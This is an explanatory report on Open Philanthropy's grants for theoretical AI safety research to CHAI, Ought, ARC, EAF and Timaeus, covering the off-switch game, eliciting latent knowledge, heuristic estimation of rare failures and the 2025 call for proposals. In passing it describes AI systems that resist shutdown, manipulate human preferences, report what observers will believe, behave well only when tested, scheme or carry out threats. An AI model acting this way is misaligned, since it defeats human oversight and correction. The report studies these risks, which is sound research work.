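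This reply does not help if the machine is confident and wrong. The household robot considered only two possibilities, that its owner wanted a tidy desk or wanted everything left alone. Perhaps the owner puts papers away only before visitors come. The robot gave that explanation a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. After enough observations, it will be almost certain that the owner wants a tidy desk. If the owner then reaches for the off switch, the robot will treat this as a mistake. The theory does not guarantee that the switch will work when the designers have made this kind of error, which is when people most need it.

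Russell acknowledged in his 2020 report that a machine with the wrong initial assumptions could come to believe it knew human preferences perfectly and resist being switched off. He claimed only that the work had "taken a bite out of" the problem, which Soares and colleagues at MIRI had defined earlier, and had made it easier to discuss which assumptions failed.

A better answer might be to give the machine such a broad range of initial possibilities that it never rules out the truth. Russell left open whether such a starting point existed, whether a computer could use it, and whether it would force a choice between safety and usefulness. A machine that takes every possibility seriously may have to ask permission for almost everything. The basic theory also assumes that preferences are stable, so a machine might satisfy people by changing what they want.

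Dewey's question of whether HRAD would apply to real systems is therefore also fair to ask about assistance games. But CHAI's theory is more directly connected to existing technology, since machine-learning researchers already train systems on human choices.

### How much of CHAI's work was theory

CHAI always combined theory with other work. CHAI's *Our Research* describes a laboratory that develops theory, runs experiments, educates the public and advises on policy. Russell's 2020 report highlighted fourteen outputs or groups of outputs from Berkeley, three of them books. Of the other eleven, about six were mainly mathematical or conceptual, including assistance games, the off-switch game and a long analysis of existential risks from AI. The rest included substantial experimental work, such as tests of assistance games with real people. The count is rough because many of the papers combine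 a theorem with an experiment.

CHAI's best-known later result was experimental. Its researchers found a simple strategy that beats Go programs stronger than any human, though no human player would fall for it (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*). Russell took this as a reason to want proofs that a system will work, since a system can perform extremely well and still have a serious weakness.

Some of CHAI's theory was very close to MIRI's. Andrew Critch studied two programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it can verify that the other will, but the other's cooperation depends on the same check, which creates an infinite regress. Critch proved that programs with limited computing power can avoid this regress and cooperate. MIRI had conjectured the result, but it was difficult to formalise rigorously enough for peer review. Critch developed his proof at MIRI and took it through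 peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

In 2020, Russell also planned research on agents that are part of the environment they reason about. This was one of MIRI's main subjects, and he hoped to work with MIRI on it. He thought a full theory of provably beneficial AI would need this research. Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI therefore paid for some work similar to the MIRI research that Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted, though it was a much smaller share of the total.

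### Academic standing in the two decisions

Open Philanthropy judged MIRI and CHAI by different standards in 2016. Its published case for CHAI included nothing like the specialist reviews of MIRI's papers. It listed topics CHAI might study, such as how to learn human values from text and video, but did not estimate how likely this research was to make AI safer. CHAI was new and had no record to examine, though Russell and his colleagues did. Open Philanthropy relied on their reputations and on the expected benefits of having a centre.

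Academic standing mattered to Open Philanthropy partly because it had worried that MIRI's isolation and manner put researchers off, and it expected Russell to have the opposite effect. CHAI's strategy also suited these concerns. Russell wrote that solutions are "irrelevant if they are ignored", and CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics.

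CHAI could also train students over several years, which MIRI could not do through workshops and short fellowships. By 2020, CHAI had about 25 PhD students. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Russell believed he was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI. Rohin Shah went to DeepMind. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reports that six students finished their doctorates and found positions between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and that CHAI researchers produced 54 papers in the same period.

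CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online. Slightly more than half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. These figures come from CHAI itself, and some of its students would probably have worked on AI safety anyway. Still, this is the sort of evidence Open Philanthropy had hoped to see when it made the founding grant.

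Open Philanthropy funded CHAI and MIRI partly for the same reasons. It expected both to bring more people into the field, and it thought other funders were unlikely to provide enough money for either. It came to give MIRI more per year than CHAI, despite MIRI's lack of academic standing. MIRI was due about $4.38 million a year for two years under the 2020 arrangements, compared with $2.39 million a year for CHAI under the 2021 renewal. These amounts are a poor measure of which organisation Open Philanthropy valued more, because MIRI had to pay all of its researchers' salaries, while CHAI's professors already had university posts.

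The field-building case for CHAI also depended less on whether its central theory was right. Even if assistance games prove unproductive, researchers trained at CHAI can move to other safety work, as Shah did when he joined DeepMind. MIRI's secrecy after 2018 weakened the same argument for funding MIRI.

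## Grants to Ought and the Alignment Research Center

Open Philanthropy funded two organisations that worked on Paul Christiano's own ideas about how to make AI safe. Christiano had helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI's papers in 2016. Ought, a nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller started after leaving a research laboratory at Stanford, studied how to split reasoning into small steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano runs, looks for mathematical ways to determine what a neural network has learned and how it will behave. The two organisations received about $4.6 million in total, less than a third of MIRI's general support.

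| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Main published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | One to three years | Important, neglected research that Christiano supported |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | Two years | Research relevant to AI alignment |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1,593,333 | Not stated | Combined judgement of the committee |
| March 2022 | ARC | $265,000 | Not stated | Strategies that industry could adopt |
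| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 | Two years | Techniques for existing and future systems |
| **Ought total** | | **$3,118,333** | | |
| **ARC total** | | **$1,515,000** | | |

All five grants were general support.

### Factored cognition

Ought studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people or AI models answer separately. It hoped to help with questions such as whether to save money or pay off a student loan. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spare. One worker looks up the loan's interest rate and answers 6 percent. A second finds that a savings account pays 4 percent. A third finds that the borrower could cope with an emergency without the $1,000. A fourth sees only these three answers and recommends paying off the loan, because that saves $60 a year and the account would earn $40. Nobody has to understand the whole problem, and a worker who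 finds a question too hard can split it again.

This matters for safety because people will increasingly have to judge answers that are too complicated for them to check. If an AI system builds its answer from small steps, a person can check any step without redoing the rest. Christiano hoped to use the same idea to train AI, in a method he called amplification. A person would answer questions with the help of several copies of a model. Developers would train a new model to imitate the combined result, and the person would then use copies of the new model to answer harder questions. Amplification was close to the "learning to reason from humans" that Dewey had found more promising than HRAD.

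Small errors can spoil a large answer, though. If a question splits into five, each of those into five more, and each of those into five again, the workers at the bottom have 125 questions to answer. If each worker is right 99 percent of the time and the result depends on every answer, the chance that all 125 are right is only:

0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 28%

If three workers answer each question independently and the majority decides, this rises to about 96 percent. But copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, and then a vote would not help much.

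Some thinking may also be impossible to divide up. A mathematician can spend months on a problem before noticing the step that solves it, and nobody knows how to turn those months into short questions for people who have never seen the problem. Ought planned to study this by building prototypes, at first mostly with human workers, so it could learn from failure long before advanced AI existed.

### Open Philanthropy's case for Ought

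Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* contains the only full explanation of these grants. Dewey, who had just spent a long time assessing MIRI, investigated the 2018 grant. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification both important and neglected. It thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and change his plans, and saw some minor signs that Ought was well run, including a place in a Stanford start-up programme. Ought would begin with conceptual research and prototypes and move towards applications later. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic publications and would treat any as a bonus.

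Open Philanthropy's other reason was that Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and, it wrote, "we trust his judgement". It disclosed that he was its technical advisor and was also giving his own money to Ought, but it did not describe this as a conflict of interest or cite an assessment by anyone with less of a stake in the idea.

Open Philanthropy had been more cautious in 2016, when it avoided some older MIRI papers because Christiano might have collaborated on them. Two years later, it counted his enthusiasm in favour of research that tested his own approach. His donation was a good sign that he meant what he said, and few other people knew the subject well. But someone who has developed an approach is likely to be too optimistic about it, so a second opinion would have been worth having. The test for renewal had the same weakness. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards more support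 if Ought's progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisors, who included Christiano.

Open Philanthropy did not publish an assessment of that progress. For the 2019 grant, it wrote only that Ought's research was relevant to AI alignment. Dewey investigated that grant too, but the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the next one about two months later. *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives almost the same explanation as Open Philanthropy gave for MIRI's 2020 grant and refers back to earlier accounts. The published reasons for this $1.59 million grant therefore came mostly from 2018, when Open Philanthropy gave Ought a third as much.

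Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives a figure of $1,333,333, which is $260,000 lower. Ought (2020) attributed that $260,000 to the partnership with Ben Delo. Delo's money never arrived, so Moskovitz and Tuna presumably covered that amount.

In February 2020, Ought announced about $3.78 million in new donations. Open Philanthropy's two latest grants made up 69 percent of this, and Christiano, one of the foundation's advisors, gave another $900,000, or 24 percent. Other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave less than $300,000 in total, so their donations provided little independent evidence that the project was promising.

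By then Ought called itself a "research-product hybrid", and it later built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists a $5 million grant for Elicit in May 2022, more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined, but does not name the donor. As Open Philanthropy had expected, Ought became more practical, and it was now much less theoretical than when Dewey had investigated it. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made another grant to Ought after 2020.

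### The two grants to ARC

Open Philanthropy said much less about ARC. For the March 2022 grant, it wrote that ARC was developing alignment strategies "that can be adopted by industry today and scaled to future machine learning systems". In its November explanation, it made nearly the same point about techniques. Neither description mentions Christiano, assesses any of ARC's research, or sets out risks and conditions for renewal.

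The descriptions also don't specify which part of ARC the money was for. Besides Christiano's theory team, ARC had a team that tested whether AI models could do dangerous things, which later left to become METR. Beth Barnes wrote about that team's evaluations of the language models GPT-4 and Claude. Open Philanthropy's wording fits the theory team better, but ARC could spend general support on either.

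Some of Open Philanthropy's money for ARC may have gone to METR when the teams separated. Kindora, a site that compiles information about grants, lists a 2025 payment of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR as a programme spin-off. Open Philanthropy is known to have given ARC $1,515,000 in total, so even if ARC passed on all of it, at least $3 million of the payment came from somewhere else.

The theory team has also raised money separately. On its *Donate to the ARC Theory project* page, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it expected to use donations for theory, but they were legally unrestricted unless a donor giving more than $10,000 arranged otherwise. ARC does not seem to have published a list of the theory team's donors since 2022. In November 2025, a year after the second of Open Philanthropy's two 2022 grants should have run out, a list of Open Philanthropy's grants showed only those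 two, and there is no public sign of a later one. The team still had funding from some source, since ARC listed five full-time researchers in December 2025, including Christiano, its executive director.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came out in December 2021, three months before the first grant. The Alignment Forum lists its authors as Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy did not mention Cotra's connection to ARC in either grant explanation, and it is not known whether she had any part in the grants.

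The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera. A thief steals it and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The people still see a diamond, but the system may have computed that the diamond is gone. That information is latent knowledge, meaning it is somewhere in the system's calculations but not in anything people can see. The people want to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on this latent knowledge.

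Developers could try to train the system on 10,000 cases where people are sure of the answer, but two different ways of answering would get all 10,000 right. A direct translator answers from the system's internal representation of the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the camera is misleading, and people cannot supply correct answers for those cases because the camera misleads them. If a few such cases get into the training data with the wrong answers, the human simulator will score better.

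More data of the same kind therefore does not solve the problem. ARC looked for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case anyone could imagine. Researchers could reject a proposal as soon as they thought of a plausible system on which it would fail, without running an experiment. This approach let them consider many ideas quickly, but ARC acknowledged that it might completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of real machine-learning models.

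ARC later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines the reasons for a system's output. In ARC's example, a camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. If researchers could describe that normal mechanism, they could raise an alarm whenever the camera showed a diamond for some other reason, even without knowing what a thief had done. The method needs a precise account of why a network behaves as it does, which ARC hoped to get from heuristic arguments.

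### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that falls short of a proof. Mathematicians use such arguments to study twin primes, pairs of prime numbers such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Near one million, about 7.2 percent of numbers are prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52 percent of the time (7.2% × 7.2%). But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which makes a pair more likely. Allowing for this and for other small divisors raises the estimate to about 0.69 percent, which is close to the true frequency, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

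ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of neural networks in the same way. It starts by assuming that the parts of a calculation are unrelated, and corrects the estimate when someone points out a relationship. This is a form of logical uncertainty, because a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fix its average output just as the definition of pi fixes every digit, but the exact answer takes far too long to work out. Christiano's theory therefore addresses the same subject as logical induction and most of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy's advisors reviewed in 2016, but ARC applies it specifically to neural networks.

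The practical purpose is to find rare failures. Suppose a system would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion. If developers test it on a million random inputs, the chance that they see even one failure is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

If a system fails about once in a billion uses, testers would need about 3 billion tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If people then used the system a billion times a day, it would fail about once a day.

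Knowledge of the system's structure could make the problem much easier. ARC gives an example of this in *Competing with sampling* (2025), and a version with smaller numbers works as follows. The failure happens only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a thousand:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

Developers can measure each condition separately. In 100,000 random inputs, they should find about 100 cases of each condition, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 percent. Multiplying the three estimates gives the failure rate to within about 17 percent, after 300,000 tests. Developers would need about 33 billion tests to get the same precision by waiting for complete failures.

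The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the system fails on one input in a thousand, a million times more often than estimated. Real networks will also have much more complicated structure than three conditions, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to calculate an estimate.

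Some failures are practically impossible to find by testing. A system might misbehave only when someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers could not construct that input, but evidence of the behaviour might still be in the system's weights.

### A standard for success

For several years ARC had no clear way to tell whether its estimates were good enough. In 2025 it adopted a standard called the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the outputs. ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

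The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a program takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and nothing in its structure suggests that its average output differs from 0. If the program outputs 1 on all 100 combinations tested, ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until it was given an explanation of why the program kept producing 1.

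This looks perverse, because most people would reasonably guess that the next output will also be 1. ARC is so strict because a capable AI system might recognise tests and behave well only during them, in which case a hundred good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and its researchers rely on their own sense of which algorithms qualify. Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers had asked whether MIRI's definitions captured the problem that motivated them, and ARC's critics can ask the same about a conjecture that uses an undefined term.

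### Results in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on networks with random weights. Its method tracks the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the numbers in one layer of a network, and uses them to estimate the same quantities in the next layer. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) reports that its methods outperform sampling on networks with very wide layers but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC's methods have also matched sampling on several problems outside AI, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers the general technique behind those results.

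Random networks do nothing useful, so it matters most whether the methods can be extended to trained ones. By November 2025 ARC had substantial but incomplete results for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second of the two layers of weights had been trained. It called this a fairly narrow setting. In 2026 it still considered good estimates for trained networks a challenge "even for tiny models".

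ARC has invited outsiders to help through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest it runs with AIcrowd. Contestants estimate the average output of random networks as accurately as possible within a fixed amount of computation, and may use any method, including ordinary sampling. Prizes total at least $100,000. The second phase uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. If sampling wins on these networks, that will be evidence against ARC's expectation that the best methods avoid it.

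*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes unsolved problems in the rest of the programme. ARC needs to recognise the structure that training puts into a network and turn it into advice for its algorithms. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent very little time on real-world inputs, or on how to define the good behaviour a system should aim for.

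Mechanistic anomaly detection was further behind. Nobody had stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set it aside. It was ARC's main hope for solving the problem of the diamond and the picture, so the problem the organisation began with remains unsolved almost five years later.

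A further theoretical obstacle comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code in a reasonable time beyond what it does on particular inputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings that well, no analysis of the finished network would reveal a rare failure. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This might work, but developers would have to cooperate from the start, and nobody could apply it to a network whose training went unrecorded.

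### Why this theory was easier to support than MIRI's

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost ten times as much as ARC. ARC's November 2022 grant came to $625,000 a year, only a little more than the first grant Open Philanthropy cautiously gave MIRI. The amounts alone therefore do not show that Open Philanthropy preferred Christiano's ideas. But MIRI was a larger organisation that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's funding, and Open Philanthropy published long reservations about MIRI's research and none about Ought's or ARC's.

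The most likely explanation is that both groups' work was connected to existing technology and could become relevant without a new kind of AI. Dewey had doubted that HRAD would ever apply to real systems, while both descriptions of ARC stressed that its methods could. Ought also planned to use machine learning from the beginning. This doesn't show that the work will succeed, and by 2026 ARC's theory still did not cover any network that people use.

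Testability is a weaker explanation for the ARC grants than it appears, because ARC adopted its current experimental standard in 2025, long after Open Philanthropy had made both grants. ARC can now check its algorithms against sampling on small networks, and a clear failure would be hard to explain away. MIRI never had a test like that for agent foundations. In 2022, however, ARC's best-known work was a report full of thought experiments, and it usually did research by imagining how proposals might fail. Ought's work was arguably more testable when Open Philanthropy first funded it.

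Open Philanthropy also knew Christiano very well, and said that this mattered in its decision to fund Ought. It very likely mattered for ARC too, because he had advised Open Philanthropy for years and had just written a report with one of its researchers. Trust of this kind can be a sensible way to choose among theories that few people can assess, but it also favors people the funder already knows. Dewey had found Christiano's arguments easier to follow than MIRI's, which may be because they were better, because Christiano's way of thinking was more familiar to him, or both.

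The foundation has since backed theory on a far larger scale. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a new organisation that plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research and to combine it with rigorous experiments. The grant is about eleven times everything MIRI received in general support. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder, with no sign of the old preference for paying half. Resolution argues that AI can now make nontrivial progress on theory and that theoretical work offers more ways to check whether an answer is right.

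## Smaller theory grants and the 2025 call for proposals

Most of Open Philanthropy's other grants for theory were far smaller than Resolution's $160 million. In July 2019 it recommended $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit that mainly worked on "s-risks", possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* lists the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so a count of only Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants would leave it out.

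### Conflict between AI systems

The grant supported general operations and some research at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In its plans for 2020, EAF said it would concentrate on conflicts involving advanced AI. It worried that a powerful AI system might threaten to cause great suffering to get its way, and then carry out the threat. Its research agenda covered how AI systems could make believable promises, how they could bargain without destructive conflict, and how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. It also covered acausal reasoning, in which agents that cannot affect one another take one another's reasoning into account. The work on acausal reasoning was close to MIRI's decision theory, but the agenda also allowed for experiments on machine-learning systems.

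One idea on the agenda was the surrogate goal. Suppose an AI system protects a group of people, and a rival threatens to do them 100 units of harm unless the system hands over some resources. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival will have to carry out the threat, the expected harm is 5 units. If the system's designers had also made it care about a worthless file as much as it cares about the people, the rival could threaten to delete the file instead. The rival would have the same bargaining power, but nobody would be hurt if the bargaining failed.

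This works only if the rival believes that the system really cares about the file. The system also must not give in to threats more easily than before, since that would make them more profitable and probably more common. Whether real AI systems could meet these conditions is a question for both theory and experiment.

Open Philanthropy did not assess this research in its explanation of the grant. It said it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work. It thought such speculative ideas could do harm if people communicated them carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values could share.

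Open Philanthropy listed no formal conditions, but EAF's account shows how it pursued this purpose. Beckstead, one of the grant's two investigators, worked with EAF on guidelines for discussing the long-term future. EAF's version advised writers to consider stressing moral cooperation and uncertainty when expressing pessimistic views, and to anticipate misunderstandings. Beckstead's version encouraged other writers to give more attention to the concerns of people working on s-risks. EAF expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

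Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that MIRI's manner put researchers off, but it funded MIRI without any known agreement about communication. With EAF, however, it helped change how the grantee presented its ideas. EAF later regretted not seeking feedback on the guidelines more systematically and not publishing them sooner.

The grant averaged $500,000 a year, about half of the $994,000 EAF budgeted for 2020. That share fits Open Philanthropy's usual preference, though Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason for the amount. EAF said the money would also support its grantmaking, so some of it may have reached individual researchers.

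EAF's research group became the Center on Long-Term Risk, an independent charity since late 2021. Open Philanthropy's later grants to EAF had a different purpose. It recommended $15,358 and then $697,268 for European policy work focused on development aid. The Center on Long-Term Risk still funds theory on a very small scale, including £1,200 in March 2026 for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents.

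### From the 2022 awards to the 2025 call

In April 2022, two months after the term of MIRI's last grant ended, Open Philanthropy announced $14,459,002 for projects chosen through an open call. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names 24 recipients, most of them at universities. One recipient, Hadfield-Menell, had co-written *The Off-Switch Game* at CHAI and now received money for research on truthful and honest AI. The call was limited to deep learning, so a project on ideal agents in general would not have qualified.

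The next call was larger and broader. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and those who passed submitted a full proposal. The main deadline was 15 April 2025, though Open Philanthropy kept accepting some applications for months afterwards.

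Open Philanthropy described 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. Four of the 21 were wholly or partly theoretical or conceptual, in the sense that their main products could be proofs, mathematical models, arguments or new research plans.

| Research area | Open Philanthropy's attitude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Favourite | Methods that use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it will do something very rare |
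| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Interested, with no special mark | Theories of what neural networks tend to learn and when they fail in new situations |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | High bar | Clear arguments about dangers and research plans, and possibly research on the nature of agency |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | High bar | Entirely new approaches for AI far more capable than people |

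The moonshots are a borderline case because a new approach could be mostly experimental. The third area with a high bar, designing more transparent language models, is mainly engineering.

### Theory about trained networks

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), a guide for applicants, was especially positive about one theory area, activation extrapolation, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's work on rare failures. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, and the method uses their usual pattern to estimate how often they will take extreme values.

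Suppose a model misbehaves whenever one internal number exceeds 6. In 10,000 tests, the number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it never exceeds 4. If it follows a normal distribution, it will exceed 6 about once in a billion inputs. Ten thousand tests would then be enough to estimate a failure rate that would otherwise take billions of tests to measure.

The weak point is the assumption about the distribution. One input in a million might belong to an unusual group for which the number is normally 8. The model would then misbehave about a thousand times as often as predicted, and 10,000 tests would have a 99 percent chance of missing the group entirely. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred projects that began with events just common enough for researchers to check the estimates by brute force.

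The second theory area concerned inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find one solution over others that fit the same data. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, this bias would determine whether developers got the honest system or the one that merely predicts what people will believe. Open Philanthropy hoped theory could help predict when training would produce scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

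Open Philanthropy still wanted experiments wherever they could answer the question. Theorists had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that their claims usually held for real networks. These requirements would have ruled out research with no prospect of applying to real systems.

### Whether research on ideal agents would have qualified

Under conceptual clarity, Open Philanthropy said it might support agent foundations research on how to identify agents, how an AI's goals might be represented separately from its beliefs, and which superintelligent minds would be "reflectively stable", meaning roughly that they would keep their goals when they reflected on or changed themselves. Demski's work on tiling agents addresses almost exactly that last question.

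Applicants would have needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and Open Philanthropy preferred some connection to experiments. Every project in the call also had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. A project on the theory of self-modifying agents might have qualified if the researcher could explain how the theory applied to language models, but a project that improved the mathematics of ideal reasoning without such a connection probably would not have.

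Open Philanthropy wrote that conceptual work had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It advised applicants with more than one idea to choose a different area. It gave the same warning about transparent language models, so its caution was not specific to theory. It also said past efforts on the moonshots had failed to make clear progress.

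In 2016 Open Philanthropy treated the chance that it was misjudging MIRI's research as an argument for a grant, but in 2025 it treated its lack of expertise as a reason to set a higher bar. A higher bar makes sense in a competition, where a doubtful proposal takes staff time away from others, but it makes a very unusual idea less likely to be considered.

Open Philanthropy was still interested in the people who developed agent foundations. Its guide recommended writings by Kosoy and by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*. It also cited Soares's critiques of other researchers' plans as examples of useful conceptual work.

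Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for wanting theory were also close to MIRI's. It expected many current safety methods to break down once AI could outsmart people, and it thought making more capable systems safe would require a "more principled theory" of how they behave. But MIRI had started with an ideal agent, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly wanted a theory of the networks developers already train.

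Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important research. It called the guide "opinionated" when sharing it on the Alignment Forum, and invited criticism of its priorities.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus, announced in October 2023, is the clearest example of another theory group that Open Philanthropy funded in these years. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records two grants for operating expenses, dated January 2025 and totalling $1,557,000. Both grants predate the call for proposals, so they were not part of it.

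Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which studies how the choice between possible solutions depends on the shape of the error around them. Some solutions need very exact settings of a network's weights. Others tolerate many combinations of changes, so far more settings give almost the same result. The theory describes this with a number λ, which is lower for the more tolerant solutions. For an ideal statistical learner with n training examples and an average error L per example, the best solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of:

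nL + λ log n

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 179 and the complicated one about 445, so the learner settles on the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it ends up with the complicated one. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples, and someone who had tested the system only before then might be surprised by how it behaved afterwards.

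If real networks change in similar ways, the theory could help developers predict when a network will develop a new and possibly dangerous way of solving a task. But the formula describes an ideal learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Timaeus (2024) listed among its main uncertainties whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities for large networks and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. Dewey had raised the same question about HRAD, but Timaeus could start testing its answer on existing systems.

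### What the known awards can show

A reasonable rule is to count grants as theory grants if their published descriptions present mathematics or conceptual argument as the main activity, and to exclude those whose descriptions give experiments equal weight. The Timaeus grants count under this rule because their description centres on a mathematical theory, even though Timaeus also runs experiments. The two 2022 grants to ARC are harder to classify because ARC also had an evaluations team then, but they can count if we assume the theory team was the main recipient.

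Two other awards cannot be counted as theory grants from the 2025 call, which shows why theory's share of it is hard to determine. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* describes a $100,000 grant for Samet Oymak's "empirical and theoretical" research. The subject fits the call, but the description does not mention the call or separate the theory from the experiments. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer, but it is unclear whether the money came from the same $40 million.

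Grants to former MIRI researchers are also hard to trace, because Open Philanthropy usually names a recipient's current institution and not past employers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) mentions nonpublic AI safety grants whose total its author did not know. Any count from published descriptions is therefore a minimum.

With that caution, the published amounts suggest that theory groups received less after MIRI's last grant. The grants to ARC and Timaeus total about $3.07 million for 2022 to 2025, well under half of what MIRI alone received in February 2020. But total spending grew rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The Timaeus grants would be about 0.4 percent of that. The grant to Resolution ended the decline in 2026.

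There is stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy funded theory in other forms. In 2016 it funded an institute with its own account of ideal reasoning. It later sought theory about neural networks and wanted researchers to check their claims against real systems. Part of the change may be in labels, since a mathematician interested in logical uncertainty could have proposed work on rare misbehaviour and competed in one of the areas Open Philanthropy favoured.

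There may also have been few theory applicants. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team the year before, which removed an obvious source of proposals. A high success rate among theory applications would suggest a shortage of applicants rather than a very high bar. Open Philanthropy presumably has the figures, since it called the request partly an experiment to learn about the demand for funding. They could still understate theorists' interest, because Open Philanthropy's warnings may have persuaded some not to apply.

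Theory research was probably not limited by money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff argued that donors had far more to give than the few available advisers could find and vet projects for. The shortage of advisers probably affects theory more than experiments, because Open Philanthropy had already said that it might be unable to tell useful proposals about the nature of agency from useless ones.
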